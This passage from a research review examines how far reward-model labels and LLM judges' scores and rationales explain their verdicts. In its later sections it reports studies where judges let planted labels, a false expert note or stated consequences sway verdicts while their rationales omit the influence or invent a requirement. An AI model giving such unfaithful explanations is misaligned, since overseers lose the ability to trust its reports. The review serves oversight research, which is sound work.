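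A fifth measure, fidelity, mostly avoids this problem. A language model reads an expert's label and judges how well it fits new examples, and fidelity is the rank correlation between those judgments and the signal used to write the label. The ranking doesn't guarantee that a label based on ten pairs will fit others. On Reddit, fidelity was 0.42 for CoCo and 0.34 for the routing method, and on 700K it was 0.36 and 0.26. This is the better evidence for CoCo, but each method's labels only had to predict that method's own signal, so the two tasks differ. The models were also trained separately, so the gain could come from the training, the ranking or both. Even with a correlation of 0.42, there are many pairs that the label doesn't fit.

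Expert advantage is harder to inflate through agreement because it compares experts on the same pairs. On this measure, CoCo did better on Reddit, with 3.2 points over five runs compared with 0.1 for the routing method, but the routing method did better on 700K, with 17.8 points compared with 1.7 for CoCo.

### Removing an expert

Agreement is also not guaranteed in the removal test, because the test changes the calculation and measures whether the verdict changes. CoCo did not clearly do better on this test. In the model trained for CoCo, the rate was 7.9% for pairs ranked by contribution and 8.3% for pairs ranked by routing weight.

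All these rates are low, partly because removing an expert changes the verdict only if the other experts, taken together, favour the other answer. If an expert contributes +0.6 to the gap and the rest contribute +0.1, the same answer wins without that expert, even though it supplied most of the gap. A low rate can therefore mean either that an expert contributes little or that the other experts favour the same answer.

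Even on the pairs that CoCo picks as most typical of an expert, the model would have picked the same answer without that expert about 92% of the time. An overseer who reads on a display that an answer won because of the statute-citation expert would therefore usually be wrong to conclude that the other answer would have won without that expert.

The rates also change erratically with the number of experts:

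| Number of experts | Removal rate, CoCo | Removal rate, routing method |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.6% | 26.7% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 11.1% |
| 20 | 7.9% | 1.3% |
| 30 | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 50 | 3.1% | 2.2% |

The main comparison uses 20 experts, where CoCo has its largest lead. The routing method is far ahead with 5 or 10 experts, and with the second underlying model it leads even with 20, by 9.7% to 7.9%. So the 1.3% figure applies to one configuration and is weak evidence about routing weights in general.

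### Features instead of experts

WIMHF had the highest removal rates in the main comparison, at 8.9% on Reddit and 7.2% on 700K. CoCo averaged 7.2% and 1.3% on the same datasets over five runs. WIMHF is neither kind of expert model; *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduced it to describe preference data.

WIMHF uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that turns a long list of numbers into features, only a few of which are active at once. Its input is the difference between the numerical representations of two answers. It learns 32 features, a language model names them, and a simple regression estimates how each one affects people's choices. Only about four features are active for a typical pair, so removing one takes away much of the evidence. WIMHF was also a weak predictor in this comparison, with 60.4% accuracy on 700K. Its totals may often be close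 to zero, where a small change can reverse the verdict. A high removal rate shows that a component matters to its model, even if that model is often wrong.

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces SARM, a reward model with a sparse autoencoder inside it. The score is a sum of feature values times fixed weights, so it is as exact a record of the last step as ArmoRM's. But the version built from Llama-3 8B has 65,536 features, with 192 active for any answer, and removing one of 192 rarely matters. In the CoCo comparison, SARM's removal rates were 1.4% on Reddit and 0.7% on 700K. Increasing a single feature's weight can still have a visible effect. When Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of one safety-related feature, the scores of safe answers to safety prompts rose and other scores were largely unchanged.

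WIMHF explains what people chose, which may differ from what a reward model learned from their choices. It has still helped developers find bad data. Movva and colleagues found that users of LMArena, a site where people vote between chatbot answers, tended to vote against refusals, including refusals of harmful requests. They reversed the preferences in the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the edited data. Accuracy on a safety benchmark rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, while guessing would score 25%.

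None of these removal tests checks whether an expert's label is right, and an expert may matter a great deal while its label names the wrong thing. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested written explanations of reward models more directly. If the explanation was that an answer won because it gave concrete examples, a language model added examples to the losing answer and removed them from the winner. The explanation passed if the reward model then scored the loser higher than before and the winner lower. Explanations by GPT-4o passed 35% to 38% of the time, depending on the reward model. Even explanations by models trained specifically to pass did so at most 48% of the time. CoCo's labels haven't been tested this way, and many plausible ones might fail.

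### What the annotators rated

CoCo's team asked five annotators to judge the labels. For each method, the team sampled five experts or features from the Reddit models and showed the annotators the ten highest-ranked examples for each one. The annotators rated from 1 to 5 how clearly the examples shared a pattern and how well the label described it. CoCo got the highest average on both ratings.

The procedure came from the earlier study of sparse experts. The annotators in that study had at least a master's degree in computer science or linguistics, and their agreement was only fair to moderate. Sparse experts' examples were significantly more coherent than those of the alternatives, but the improvement in description quality wasn't significant.

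These ratings measure whether a label sums up ten examples chosen to show the pattern most clearly. An overseer would see the label next to an ordinary verdict, which the label might describe poorly. The annotators also never had to decide whether a verdict was right, so their ratings cannot show whether the labels would lead anyone to reject a wrong verdict.

*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) came a little closer by asking people to use descriptions instead of rating them. Fifteen people scored answers using a description of an objective, a rubric and examples. Their scores correlated at 0.497 with a model's, which suggests that they partly understood the description. But applying a standard is a different task from noticing when a model has applied it badly.

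Suppose the statute-citation expert helps a reply win because the reply cites a law that doesn't exist. The expert's label would be accurate, since the expert does favour citations, but it would be the same if the law were real. An overseer might take the label as a reason to look up the law or as a reason to trust the reply.

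## Attribute scores from judge models: two audits

Unlike ArmoRM, a judge model that returns attribute scores usually doesn't calculate its verdict from them, so the verdict may not follow from the scores. The scores may also all reflect one overall impression of the answer. Researchers can't determine either from a single reply, so they look for patterns across thousands of them.

### Predicting the verdict from the scores

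Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user queries on which a judge model compares each tested model's answer with a baseline model's. They asked judges to compare the two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, using a five-step scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". The judges then had to consider how much each quality should count for the task and give an overall verdict on the same scale. The instructions ruled out any other criteria.

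If a judge follows these instructions, its attribute scores should predict its verdicts. Feuer and colleagues call the degree to which they do *schematic adherence*. They turned the steps into numbers and fitted this equation to each judge's replies:

o = β₀ + Σⱼ βⱼ · fⱼ + error

Here o is the overall verdict, fⱼ is the score for attribute j, and βⱼ is the weight that fits the replies best. They also fitted a version with squares and products of the scores, which can capture rules such as "style counts only if the answer is correct". Schematic adherence is the higher of the two R² values:

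R² = 1 − Σ(o − ô)² / Σ(o − ō)²

where ô is the predicted verdict and ō is the average verdict. An R² of 1 means that the attribute scores predict every verdict exactly, and 0 means that they do no better than guessing the average every time.

In the invented example below, two judges give the same scores for correctness and style on four questions, but reach different verdicts. Positive numbers favour answer A.

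| Question | Correctness | Style | Verdict, judge 1 | Verdict, judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | +2 | +2 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |

For judge 1, the best linear rule is 0.5 plus the correctness score. Its squared errors add up to 1, while the verdicts' squared distances from their average add up to 5, so R² is 0.8. For judge 2, the best rule is 0.5 plus half the correctness score, the squared errors add up to 4, and R² is 0.2. Question 4 shows what has gone wrong, since judge 2 scores answer A as worse on both qualities and then prefers it. (Adding the product of the two scores would fit all four verdicts perfectly for either judge, so the measure needs many more comparisons than terms.)

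The real judges varied about as widely as the invented ones:

| Judge | R², linear | R², with squares and products |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| QwQ-32B, giving reasons | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| QwQ-32B, no reasons | 0.37–0.38 | 0.39–0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, giving reasons | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, no reasons | 0.07–0.10 | 0.10–0.13 |

Someone who read DeepSeek-R1-32B's attribute scores as the reasons for its verdict would therefore have been mostly wrong. GPT-4o-mini's scores were a much better guide, though they didn't explain about a quarter of the variance. All four models are old, and newer judges may do better.

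### What a low R² leaves open

Some of the low values come from lost data. When the software couldn't find a score in a judge's reply, it recorded "no preference", which weakens any link between scores and verdicts. This happened with 0.06% of GPT-4o-mini's scores and 8% to 40% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's, depending on the set-up. Lost data can't explain all the low values, because QwQ-32B lost at most about 5% of its scores and still had an R² below 0.5.

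A five-step scale also loses information, because a judge whose true leaning is 0.4 of a step has to write either 0 or 1. The loss is usually modest. If leanings vary with a standard deviation of one step, rounding the verdicts lowers a perfect R² only to about 0.92. Rounding does more harm when most leanings are close to a tie.

A more serious objection is that judges were told to weigh the qualities differently for each task, while the R² comes from one set of weights for all tasks. Suppose a judge decides factual questions purely on correctness and creative ones purely on style, and sees each combination in the table above once for each kind of question. Its verdicts follow its own scores exactly. Yet the best single set of weights gives each quality 0.5, and R² is only 0.5, which adding squares and products of the scores doesn't improve.

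But this defence gets weaker the more alike the attributes are. If correctness and style had a correlation of 0.93, the same judge would get an R² of about 0.97, because it hardly matters which of two nearly identical scores decides the verdict. Feuer and colleagues report correlations above 0.93 between most attributes. If these hold for single comparisons and not just for averages, changing weights can explain very little, and the verdicts must depend heavily on noise or on something the scores leave out.

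Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, go further and treat the unexplained part as a bias. They use √(1 − R²) as one measure of how far to distrust a judge, then compress its scores and add random noise to limit the effect of that bias. This seems too strict, because a judge that sensibly changed how it weighted the attributes from task to task would count as biased.

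A high R² doesn't prove faithfulness either. A judge could give the same overall score for all five attributes and the verdict, and its R² would be 1.

Asking for the verdict and each attribute separately avoids one source of false agreement, because the judge can't adjust one to fit another in the same reply. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with 21 judges, 87 attributes and 50,013 pairs of answers. For each judge, they fitted weights to predict its overall choices from its attribute judgments, and the predictions matched its choices about 82% of the time. This isn't comparable with an R² of 0.82, since guessing between two answers would already get about half right. The result suggests that attribute judgments can reveal a lot about a judge's verdicts, at least when as many as 87 attributes are used.

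However, the weights differed considerably between judges, and each judge's weights stayed much the same when Cao and colleagues refitted them on another half of the data. Gemma-3-27B's choices depended more on empathy than on correctness. In one case, 19 judges compared two answers about home workouts. All 19 found one answer more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent judgment on insight found the other more insightful, but they split 8 to 11 on which was better overall. Across the data, when two judges agreed on every attribute that could be compared, they still chose different winners 14.5% of the time. An overseer who sees only the attribute scores doesn't know how the judge weighted them, and can't safely assume it used the weights they would. Cao and colleagues also warn that the fitted weights describe a judge's behaviour and not its internal computation.

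### Why the scores rise and fall together

High correlations like those in the Arena-Hard audit also appear in education. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (Zhao, Jiao and Xu, 2026) examined the scores that three judge models gave 3,041 answers by computer science students. The scores for coverage, reasoning and terminology correlated with each other at 0.82 to 0.99. For one judge, the other two scores predicted about 98% of the variance in the coverage score, so very little of that variance was specific to coverage. Zhao and colleagues warn that the neat format may create unwarranted confidence in the diagnostic detail.

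Such overlap also makes fitted weights hard to interpret. When Zhao and colleagues used DeepSeek's three scores to predict the teacher's grade, terminology got a negative weight, although on its own it had a correlation of 0.65 with that grade. The negative weight is not evidence that good terminology lowered students' grades, because little of the terminology score is independent of the other two scores, and the weight on that small remainder can be positive or negative.

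Still, high correlations don't prove that a judge has merged the qualities. A student who understands the material will usually cover more of it, reason better and use the right terms. On Arena-Hard Auto, the answers came from models as different as GPT-4 and OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, and a barely coherent answer is bad in nearly every respect. The judges there were also told that short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness, which links those two scores by design.

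Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows how much a related statistic, which measures how consistently checklist items rise and fall together, depends on the answers being marked. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-item checklists, and the statistic was 0.522. The correct marks gave 0.523. In simulations with the judge's error rate held fixed, changing how much the answers differed in quality moved the statistic from 0.01 to 0.68. Correlations between attributes also depend on the answers, and will usually be higher in a mixture of excellent and terrible answers than in a set of answers of similar quality.

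People's scores for different attributes can overlap just as much. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) note in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* that correctness and overall helpfulness have a correlation of 0.94 in HelpSteer2, a dataset of human ratings.

A better test uses answers known to be weak in one respect. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) reports that judges tend to give similar scores across qualities even when some are objectively weaker. It calls this "criteria entanglement bias" and finds it strong in creative writing and milder in role-play. So at least some of the overlap comes from the judges rather than the answers, though it is difficult to measure how much.

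### Measuring what is left after quality

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) approaches this problem through *halo*, the known tendency of examiners to let their overall impression of an essay influence the marks they give for separate skills. Sunkavalli had 12 judge models score 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and 11 of the same models score 1,400 English essays. He pre-registered the study, writing down the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the data.

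The Portuguese essays are marked on five skills, each scored from 0 to 200 in steps of 40. The raw correlations between a judge's five marks ranged from 0.48 to 0.79, but good writers tend to be good at several of these skills. Sunkavalli therefore fitted a statistical model that estimates the quality of each essay, the harshness of each judge and the difficulty of each skill, and uses these estimates to predict the mark a judge will give. The actual mark minus the predicted mark is the *residual*.

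Suppose the model predicts that a judge will give an essay about 120 for each of five skills, and the judge gives 160 for all five. Each residual is then about +40. If the judge gives another essay 80 for every skill, and the predictions were again about 120, each residual is about −40. When residuals keep moving together like this, it suggests that the judge rated the whole essay high or low. If the judge had given the first essay 160 for grammar and 80 for argument, those two residuals would have had opposite signs. *Residual halo* is the average correlation between residuals over all ten pairs of skills.

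The average across the judges was 0.264, with individual judges between 0.15 and 0.49. Some overlap therefore remains, but much less than you would infer from the raw correlations.

The method can miss a halo effect that all the judges share, because it estimates an essay's quality largely from their marks. If every judge raises all five marks for long essays because they are long, the method will treat those essays as better, and the shared halo will disappear from the residuals. Residual halo therefore mainly measures halo effects specific to one judge.

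### A comparison with people that reversed

Sunkavalli compared the judges' halo with that of trained people. Two trained raters had marked each English essay, and in two of the four sets they had also marked separate traits. The raters' residual halo was between 0.00 and 0.07 in one of these sets and 0.26 in the other, for an overall baseline of 0.148. The judges' residual halo was 0.264, which is 0.116 higher and just past the margin of 0.10 that he had set in advance.

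But this compared judges marking Portuguese essays with people marking English ones. In a follow-up that he had not pre-registered, Sunkavalli had the judges score the same traits on the same English essays and put everyone into one statistical model:

| Essay set | Judges' residual halo | Human raters' residual halo |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07–0.36 (median 0.19) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27–0.58 (median 0.37) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

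Now the people showed more halo than most of the judges. Sunkavalli treats this as the better estimate but considers the question unresolved. He adds that he might not have run the check if the first result had been the opposite.

His caution seems right, because the human raters' figures changed so much. The same people marking the same essays had a residual halo of at most 0.26 when the model included only them, and at least 0.36 when it included the judges. The blind spot may explain this. With 11 judges and two people in the model, an essay's estimated quality mostly reflects the judges' marks. If the people rated an essay more highly than the judges did, all of their marks would be above the prediction, and this would look like halo even if each mark were careful and independent. The reversal therefore removes the evidence that judges are worse than people, but it gives little reason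 to think they are better.

### Asking about one quality at a time

One remedy is to ask for each score in a separate call, so that the judge's earlier scores aren't in its context. Sunkavalli tried this with six cheap judges on 125 of the Portuguese essays. Residual halo fell for five of the six judges, and the median fell from 0.31 to 0.16.

This result is promising but exploratory. Part of the fall in correlation may be noise, because the judges ran with some randomness. Separate calls make the random errors in the five marks independent, which lowers the correlation between the marks even if the judge is no better at telling the skills apart. A fairer test would check whether the separate marks are closer to the marks experts give for each skill.

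Scoring each criterion in a separate call also removes the effect of the order in which a prompt lists the criteria. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) rearranged the criteria in prompts that asked for several scores at once and found that a criterion's position had a statistically significant effect on its score in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. A low fluency score may therefore be partly due to fluency being listed last.

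There is some evidence that judges can tell qualities apart when asked about them one at a time. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) had two judges score news summaries for coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance, asking about one criterion per call. Experts had also rated the summaries on all four. Haldar and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for features inside the judges that were active more often on summaries the experts had rated well, or more often on those rated badly. Each criterion had its own set of such features, which suggests that the judges weren't applying one general idea of quality to all four.

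Haldar and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict the experts' ratings from the judges' internal states. In most cases, the classifiers agreed with the experts better than the judges' own scores did. The difference was largest for fluency, where Gemma 3's agreement with the experts rose from −0.42 to as much as 0.58, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. But the classifiers had the advantage of learning from expert ratings, so they could correct for a judge that was too harsh. The judges may well have been too harsh on fluency, since their instructions penalized formatting problems and every summary was in lower case. Even so, a judge's internal states may separate qualities that its written scores mix together.

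Separate calls change less for other purposes. Feuer and colleagues found that scoring qualities in isolation changed the tested models' scores dramatically but largely preserved their ranking. Rao and Callison-Burch had three judges score nine sets of human-rated texts, both with separate calls and with the whole rubric at once, and reached the same main conclusions either way. Scoring the whole rubric at once cut costs by 19% to 45%. In both modes, the judges agreed with each other more than with the human ratings on all seven sets that used graded scales, so an overseer shouldn't take agreement between several judges on an attribute as independent confirmation. Separate calls can stop one score from influencing the next, but they don't remove a judge's mistakes about the quality itself.

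So a developer who only needs to rank models may reasonably save the money that separate calls would cost. Paying for them makes more sense for someone who wants to know whether an answer is weak on accuracy or on clarity.

### Harsh judges and reversed scales

Even a score that tracks the right quality may be too high or too low, depending on the judge model. In Sunkavalli's study, Llama 3.3 70B, the most lenient judge, scored the Portuguese essays an average of 30 points out of 1,000 above the human reference scores, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, the harshest, scored the same essays an average of 189 points below them. That 219-point gap is about 44 points per skill, more than a full step on the marking scale. On the English essays, two trained people differed by about 1% of the scale on average, and the judges by 15% to 33%.

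The usual checks can miss this because correlation with human scores ignores a constant difference. That correlation was between 0.47 and 0.56 for every judge. Updates can also change a judge's harshness without warning. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average score by 133 points, so anyone comparing profiles from before and after the update would have seen a false decline.

Sunkavalli's remedy is to have people mark a small sample of essays and adjust the judge's scores to match. With a pass mark of 600, the harsh judge Nova Lite failed 56% of all essays that the human reference passed. Adjusting its average score using 100 human-marked essays cut this to 10% of all essays. But another 16% now passed when they should have failed, so the judge still gave the wrong result for about a quarter of all essays. A fixed correction can't remove disagreements over individual essays,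 and on some of the English sets a judge's harshness also depended on how good the essay was.

The numbers on the scale can also affect the score. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed the numbering on rubrics where 5 meant excellent, so that 1 meant excellent, and left the descriptions unchanged. They then subtracted each new score from 6 to convert it back to the original scale. If a judge follows the descriptions, its converted scores should match its original ones.

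Judges don't always give the same score twice, even with an unchanged rubric, so Kim and colleagues also ran the original rubric a second time. On news summaries, Gemma-4-31B gave the same score 97.7% of the time when rerun, but only 80.8% of the time when the scale was reversed. Ordinary randomness doesn't explain this drop of 16.9 percentage points. GPT-5.4 matched its original scores 81.9% of the time after the reversal, but only 86.2% of the time when rerun, so its drop was about 4 points. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, reversing the scale lowered agreement in 34 of 35 cases, though some of the drops were too small to matter.

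For someone reading a profile, the differences between qualities matter most. On the summaries, six of the seven judges were most affected on coherence or relevance and least affected on consistency with the source. Kim and colleagues hypothesize that a judge's scores are steadier when it can check the text against something. Safety was an exception, as it was among the most affected qualities on another benchmark despite fairly explicit criteria. Scores of 4 for coherence and 4 for consistency can look equally reliable in a table even when one depends much more on how somebody numbered the scale.

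Averaging the scores from both directions brought them closer to human ratings for 13 of 14 combinations of judge and benchmark. The improvements were small, and the method doubles the number of calls.

### Reading a profile

If a judge gives an answer 4 out of 5 for accuracy, completeness, clarity and tone, and an overall verdict of "good", an overseer should treat this as roughly one favourable opinion, not as four separate findings that support the verdict. The 4 for accuracy is weak evidence that the facts have been checked, because it may mostly reflect a good impression of the answer.

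A profile of 4, 4, 1 and 4 is more useful. The halo effect pulls scores together, so an outlying score is more likely to reflect something specific about the answer. It could still come from randomness or the criterion's position in the list. The overseer can request that score again in a separate call and, if it stays low, look for the fault in the answer.

What a score of 1 means depends on the judge. It is more informative if the judge rarely gives a 1 to answers that people consider acceptable, which the overseer can check using a sample that people have marked, and less so if the judge gives a 1 to half of all answers. Comparing a 1 with another judge's 3, or with a score from before an update, can be worse than having no comparison.

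An overseer also can't use the profile to explain the verdict unless someone has measured how well this judge's scores predict its verdicts on similar tasks. Without that measurement, the overseer can still look for clear contradictions, such as a judge that scores answer A lower on every quality but still picks it as the better answer. A contradiction is a good reason to read both answers before accepting the scores or the verdict, because it doesn't show which of the two is wrong.

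## Judges shown irrelevant labels: do their rationales admit the influence?

A rationale is harder to check than a set of attribute scores because researchers can't fit an equation to prose. Instead, they plant irrelevant information, as Chua and Evans did with their hints, and if it changes the verdict, they check whether the rationale mentions it.

Suppose a judge model compares a short answer about storing eggs, labeled with the date 2025, with a long one labeled 1950, and picks the short answer. When the dates are swapped and nothing else changes, it picks the long answer. Unless the judge's verdicts vary randomly between runs, the dates decided at least one of the two. If neither rationale mentions a date, at least one leaves out the deciding factor.

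### Six judges and six kinds of label

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues ran this test in *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) with labels for the date of writing, the source (a human, an expert, a language model or unknown), and the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Each label was an invented one-sentence statement, such as "Response 1 was written recently (in 2025)." Under each arrangement of labels, six judge models compared 100 pairs of factual explanations from Reddit and 100 pairs of creative texts. The judges returned the number of the better answer and a brief reason. The researchers then counted the rationales that explicitly referred to the label, for example by praising an answer for being more current.

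These are some of the results for the date label:

| Judge | Texts | Shift towards the newer date (points) | Rationales that mention the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Factual | 30 | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | Factual | 37 | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Factual | 37 | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B | Factual | 32 | 57% |
| GPT-4o | Creative | 16 | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Creative | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Creative | 29 | 5% |
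| Claude 3 Haiku | Creative | 71 | 0% |

On factual questions, the date shifted GPT-4o's and Qwen3-235B's judgments about equally, but GPT-4o's rationales never mentioned it, while Qwen3-235B's did more than half the time. On creative writing, the date shifted Qwen3-235B's judgments almost as much, but its rationales hardly ever mentioned it. So a developer who tests a judge on one kind of text can't assume that its rationales will disclose the influence as often on another.

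Marioriyad and colleagues define "shift" in two ways. In their text, it is the share of verdicts that flip when the labels trade places. In the caption of their date table, it is how often the judge picks the first answer when that answer has the newer date, minus how often it does so when that answer has the older date. The reported figures must be differences, because some of the gender figures are negative and a share can't be negative.

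For example, a judge might pick the first answer in 65 of 100 pairs when it has the newer date and in 35 when it has the older one, a shift of 30 points. That shift could come from 30 pairs flipping towards the newer date and none away from it, or from 40 flipping towards it and 10 away, which makes 50 flips. The reported figure is therefore the smallest number of flips that could have occurred. One advantage of using this difference over a comparison with unlabelled answers is that a constant preference for the first answer cancels out.

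Education had the largest effect of any label. On creative writing, Qwen3-235B shifted by 74 points towards the "educated" author and mentioned education in 13% of its rationales. Claude 3 Haiku shifted by 65 points and mentioned it in 1.5%. Source labels had smaller effects on most judges, but the rationales almost never mentioned these labels. GPT-4o shifted by 7 points towards a human author and 18 points towards an expert, each compared with an unknown author, and its rationales mentioned neither label.

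The shifts for gender were between −6 and +4 points, and no rationale mentioned gender. With 100 pairs, differences this small could easily be due to chance. Flips in opposite directions could also have cancelled out, so the small shifts are weaker evidence of neutrality than they appear.

### What a mention or a silence can show

In the clearest cases, the judge's choices shifted a lot and its rationales never mentioned the label. Claude 3 Haiku's shift of 71 points means that it chose a different winner in at least 71 of the 100 pairs of creative texts when the dates were swapped. None of its 200 rationales mentioned a date, so an overseer could have read them all without learning that the dates decided most of the comparisons.

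When some rationales mention the label, the percentages don't show whether those are the ones where it mattered. On factual questions, 114 of Qwen3-235B's 200 rationales (57%) mentioned the date and 86 didn't. At least 32 pairs flipped, and anywhere from none to all of their 64 rationales could have mentioned the date. The range is narrower for the same judge's results for education on creative writing. At least 74 pairs flipped, but only 26 of all 200 rationales mentioned education, so at least 122 of the 148 rationales in those pairs didn't mention it.

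A judge can also mention a label that had little or no effect on its verdict, so a high mention rate doesn't guarantee that the rationales are faithful. On factual questions, Qwen3-235B referred to the author's ethnicity in 46% of its rationales, while its verdicts shifted by only 3 points. Some of these mentions may have been statements that ethnicity was irrelevant. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) distinguishes perceiving a cue from using it. In its tests, judges that preferred an answer with citations described it as better supported or easier to verify, but GPT-5.5 also mentioned citations in some rationales for ties.

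A rationale that doesn't mention the label is incomplete, but the reasons it does give may be true or false. In the egg example, the first rationale might praise the short answer for being direct and the second might praise the long answer for being complete. Both statements would be true, but they wouldn't explain why directness won in one run and completeness in the other. If each rationale called its own winner the more accurate answer, one of them would be wrong. An overseer normally sees only one rationale, so they can't make this comparison.

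*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) distinguishes fabricated explanations from evasive ones, though in models that weren't acting as judges. The experiment planted a thought in a model's reasoning that led it to leave an expected item out of a list, then asked the model why the item was missing. A judge model sorted the replies by whether they disclosed the planted thought, fabricated another reason or evaded the question. Marioriyad and colleagues counted mentions of the label, which doesn't separate fabrication from evasion or show whether the stated reasons are good ones.

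The instructions may partly explain why the judges didn't mention the labels more often. The judges had to say why the chosen response was better, and a natural answer is about the response, not its label. They also had to give their choice before their reason. Asking for reasoning first, or for everything that influenced the choice, might produce more mentions of the labels.

Some of the labels may also be relevant. An explanation from 1950 is more likely to be out of date, and a judge that can't verify every claim might reasonably take that into account. But if the date is a good reason for a score, the rationale should mention it. This defence of using the label is much weaker for creative writing, where Claude 3 Haiku had its 71-point shift.

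### Judges from 2026

All six judges are old by now, and GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku date from 2024. Studies of newer judges have planted other kinds of information, and none gives a directly comparable mention rate.

The most detailed evidence comes from Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and two open-weight models as judges of work done by AI agents, such as fixing software or reorganizing files. The judges could check the facts themselves, using tools to run code, query databases and inspect the agent's work.

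Each judge first assessed a piece of work three times, and the majority decided its verdict. It then assessed the same work three more times with a note in its instructions claiming that a domain expert had reached the opposite verdict. Automatic tests established the right answer. In the worst combination of judge and dataset, 40% of the verdicts that had been correct were reversed when the false note was added. Some of these reversals may have been random, because taking the majority of three runs reduces random changes but doesn't remove them.

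In one case, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. Without the note, the judge confirmed that all 200 were there and passed the work with 0.99 confidence. With the note, it confirmed the same facts and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, but failed the work, explaining, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence." The judge disclosed the influence, so an overseer who reads the rationale can see that the verdict contradicts the evidence.

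In another case, the task required three distinct, non-empty macros for a text editor. The judge confirmed that the work met every requirement, and speculated in its working notes about what the earlier reviewer had objected to. It then scored the work 88% complete, compared with 100% without the note, saying that two of the macros weren't meaningful enough, which the task had never required. The final explanation, as the paper quotes it, gives this invented requirement and doesn't mention the expert. An overseer who read only that explanation would probably question the macros rather than the expert's influence on the score.

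A panel of three models sorted the reversals by cause. In 67% of Sonnet 4.6's reversals and 75% of Opus 4.7's, the judge reached the right conclusion and then overrode it, as in the database case. Opus 4.7 was itself on the panel and broke ties. The open-weight judges more often invented evidence or stopped checking too early. The paper doesn't report how many of the final rationales mentioned the expert, so it shows that 2026 judges sometimes admit an influence, but not how often.

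In a separate test, Sonnet 4.6 marked which kinds of error a failed piece of work contained, and the wording of the note affected its verdicts. Telling the judge that the errors were present had a much larger effect than asking it to check for them. The effect was also larger when the note used "definitely" instead of "might", and when it was attributed to a domain expert instead of an earlier judge model. A note that named a source but contained no claim had about the same effect as filler text of the same length. A casual remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work still reversed about one in ten correct verdicts.

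Developers who pass a first reviewer's opinion to a second judge therefore create the same problem as audits that show people the verdict before they decide. A rationale like the one about macros makes the problem worse, because it makes the agreement look independent.

Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, told three judges what their verdicts would lead to, for example that low scores would cause the model under test to be retrained, or that high scores would lead to its release to millions of users. The judges mostly became more lenient. In the largest shift across 72 comparisons, DeepSeek-R1-32B marked 23.3% of borderline harmful answers as unsafe, down from 33.1% without the added sentence. The typical shift was smaller.

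A keyword search of that judge's 4,560 reasoning traces found no reference to the consequences. Gupta and colleagues describe this count as a lower bound, since a judge can register something without writing it down. The search could also have missed unusual phrasing. Still, the judge wrote these traces before its verdict and wasn't limited to a brief reason, so the lack of acknowledgment that Marioriyad and colleagues found probably isn't only a product of short rationales written afterwards. The judges in this study are also fairly old, though the study is from 2026.

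*Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) tested a label that people might not notice, the filename. It found a small, persistent bias towards texts whose filenames credited a person rather than a language model. Effects specific to individual texts were often larger, and varied so much that they made the persistent bias harder to detect. An average can hide these effects, because a label's benefit to one text may nearly cancel its harm to another. A developer could scramble filenames and other metadata before judging, which removes the problem without anyone having to find it in a rationale.

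The same precaution makes sense for human reviewers. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people and language models rated the logic of comments with source labels attached. The labels biased people's ratings more than those of GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. An overseer who sees the same labels as the judge may share its bias and so agree with its verdict.

### When the explanation changes and the verdict does not

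A label can also affect the rationale without changing the verdict. Tapwal and colleagues looked for this in five small judge models (7 to 9 billion parameters) that compared summaries of documents. In most of the experiments, one language model had written both summaries, so they differed little in quality. Two people checked 100 of the pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

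The labels described one summary as the work of a language model and the other as the work of a traditional summarizing program. There were five conditions:

- **Blind:** no labels.
- **True:** the assigned labels, which the study treats as correct.
- **Flipped:** the same labels, swapped.
- **Placebo:** credible-looking badges with no information in them.
- **Reveal-after:** flipped labels first, then the true ones once the judge had decided.

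In the simplest set-up, the judge gives a verdict and then a short explanation. The table shows how many times out of 1,000 each judge picked summary 1, which had the "language model" label in the true condition:

| Judge | Blind | True | Flipped | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
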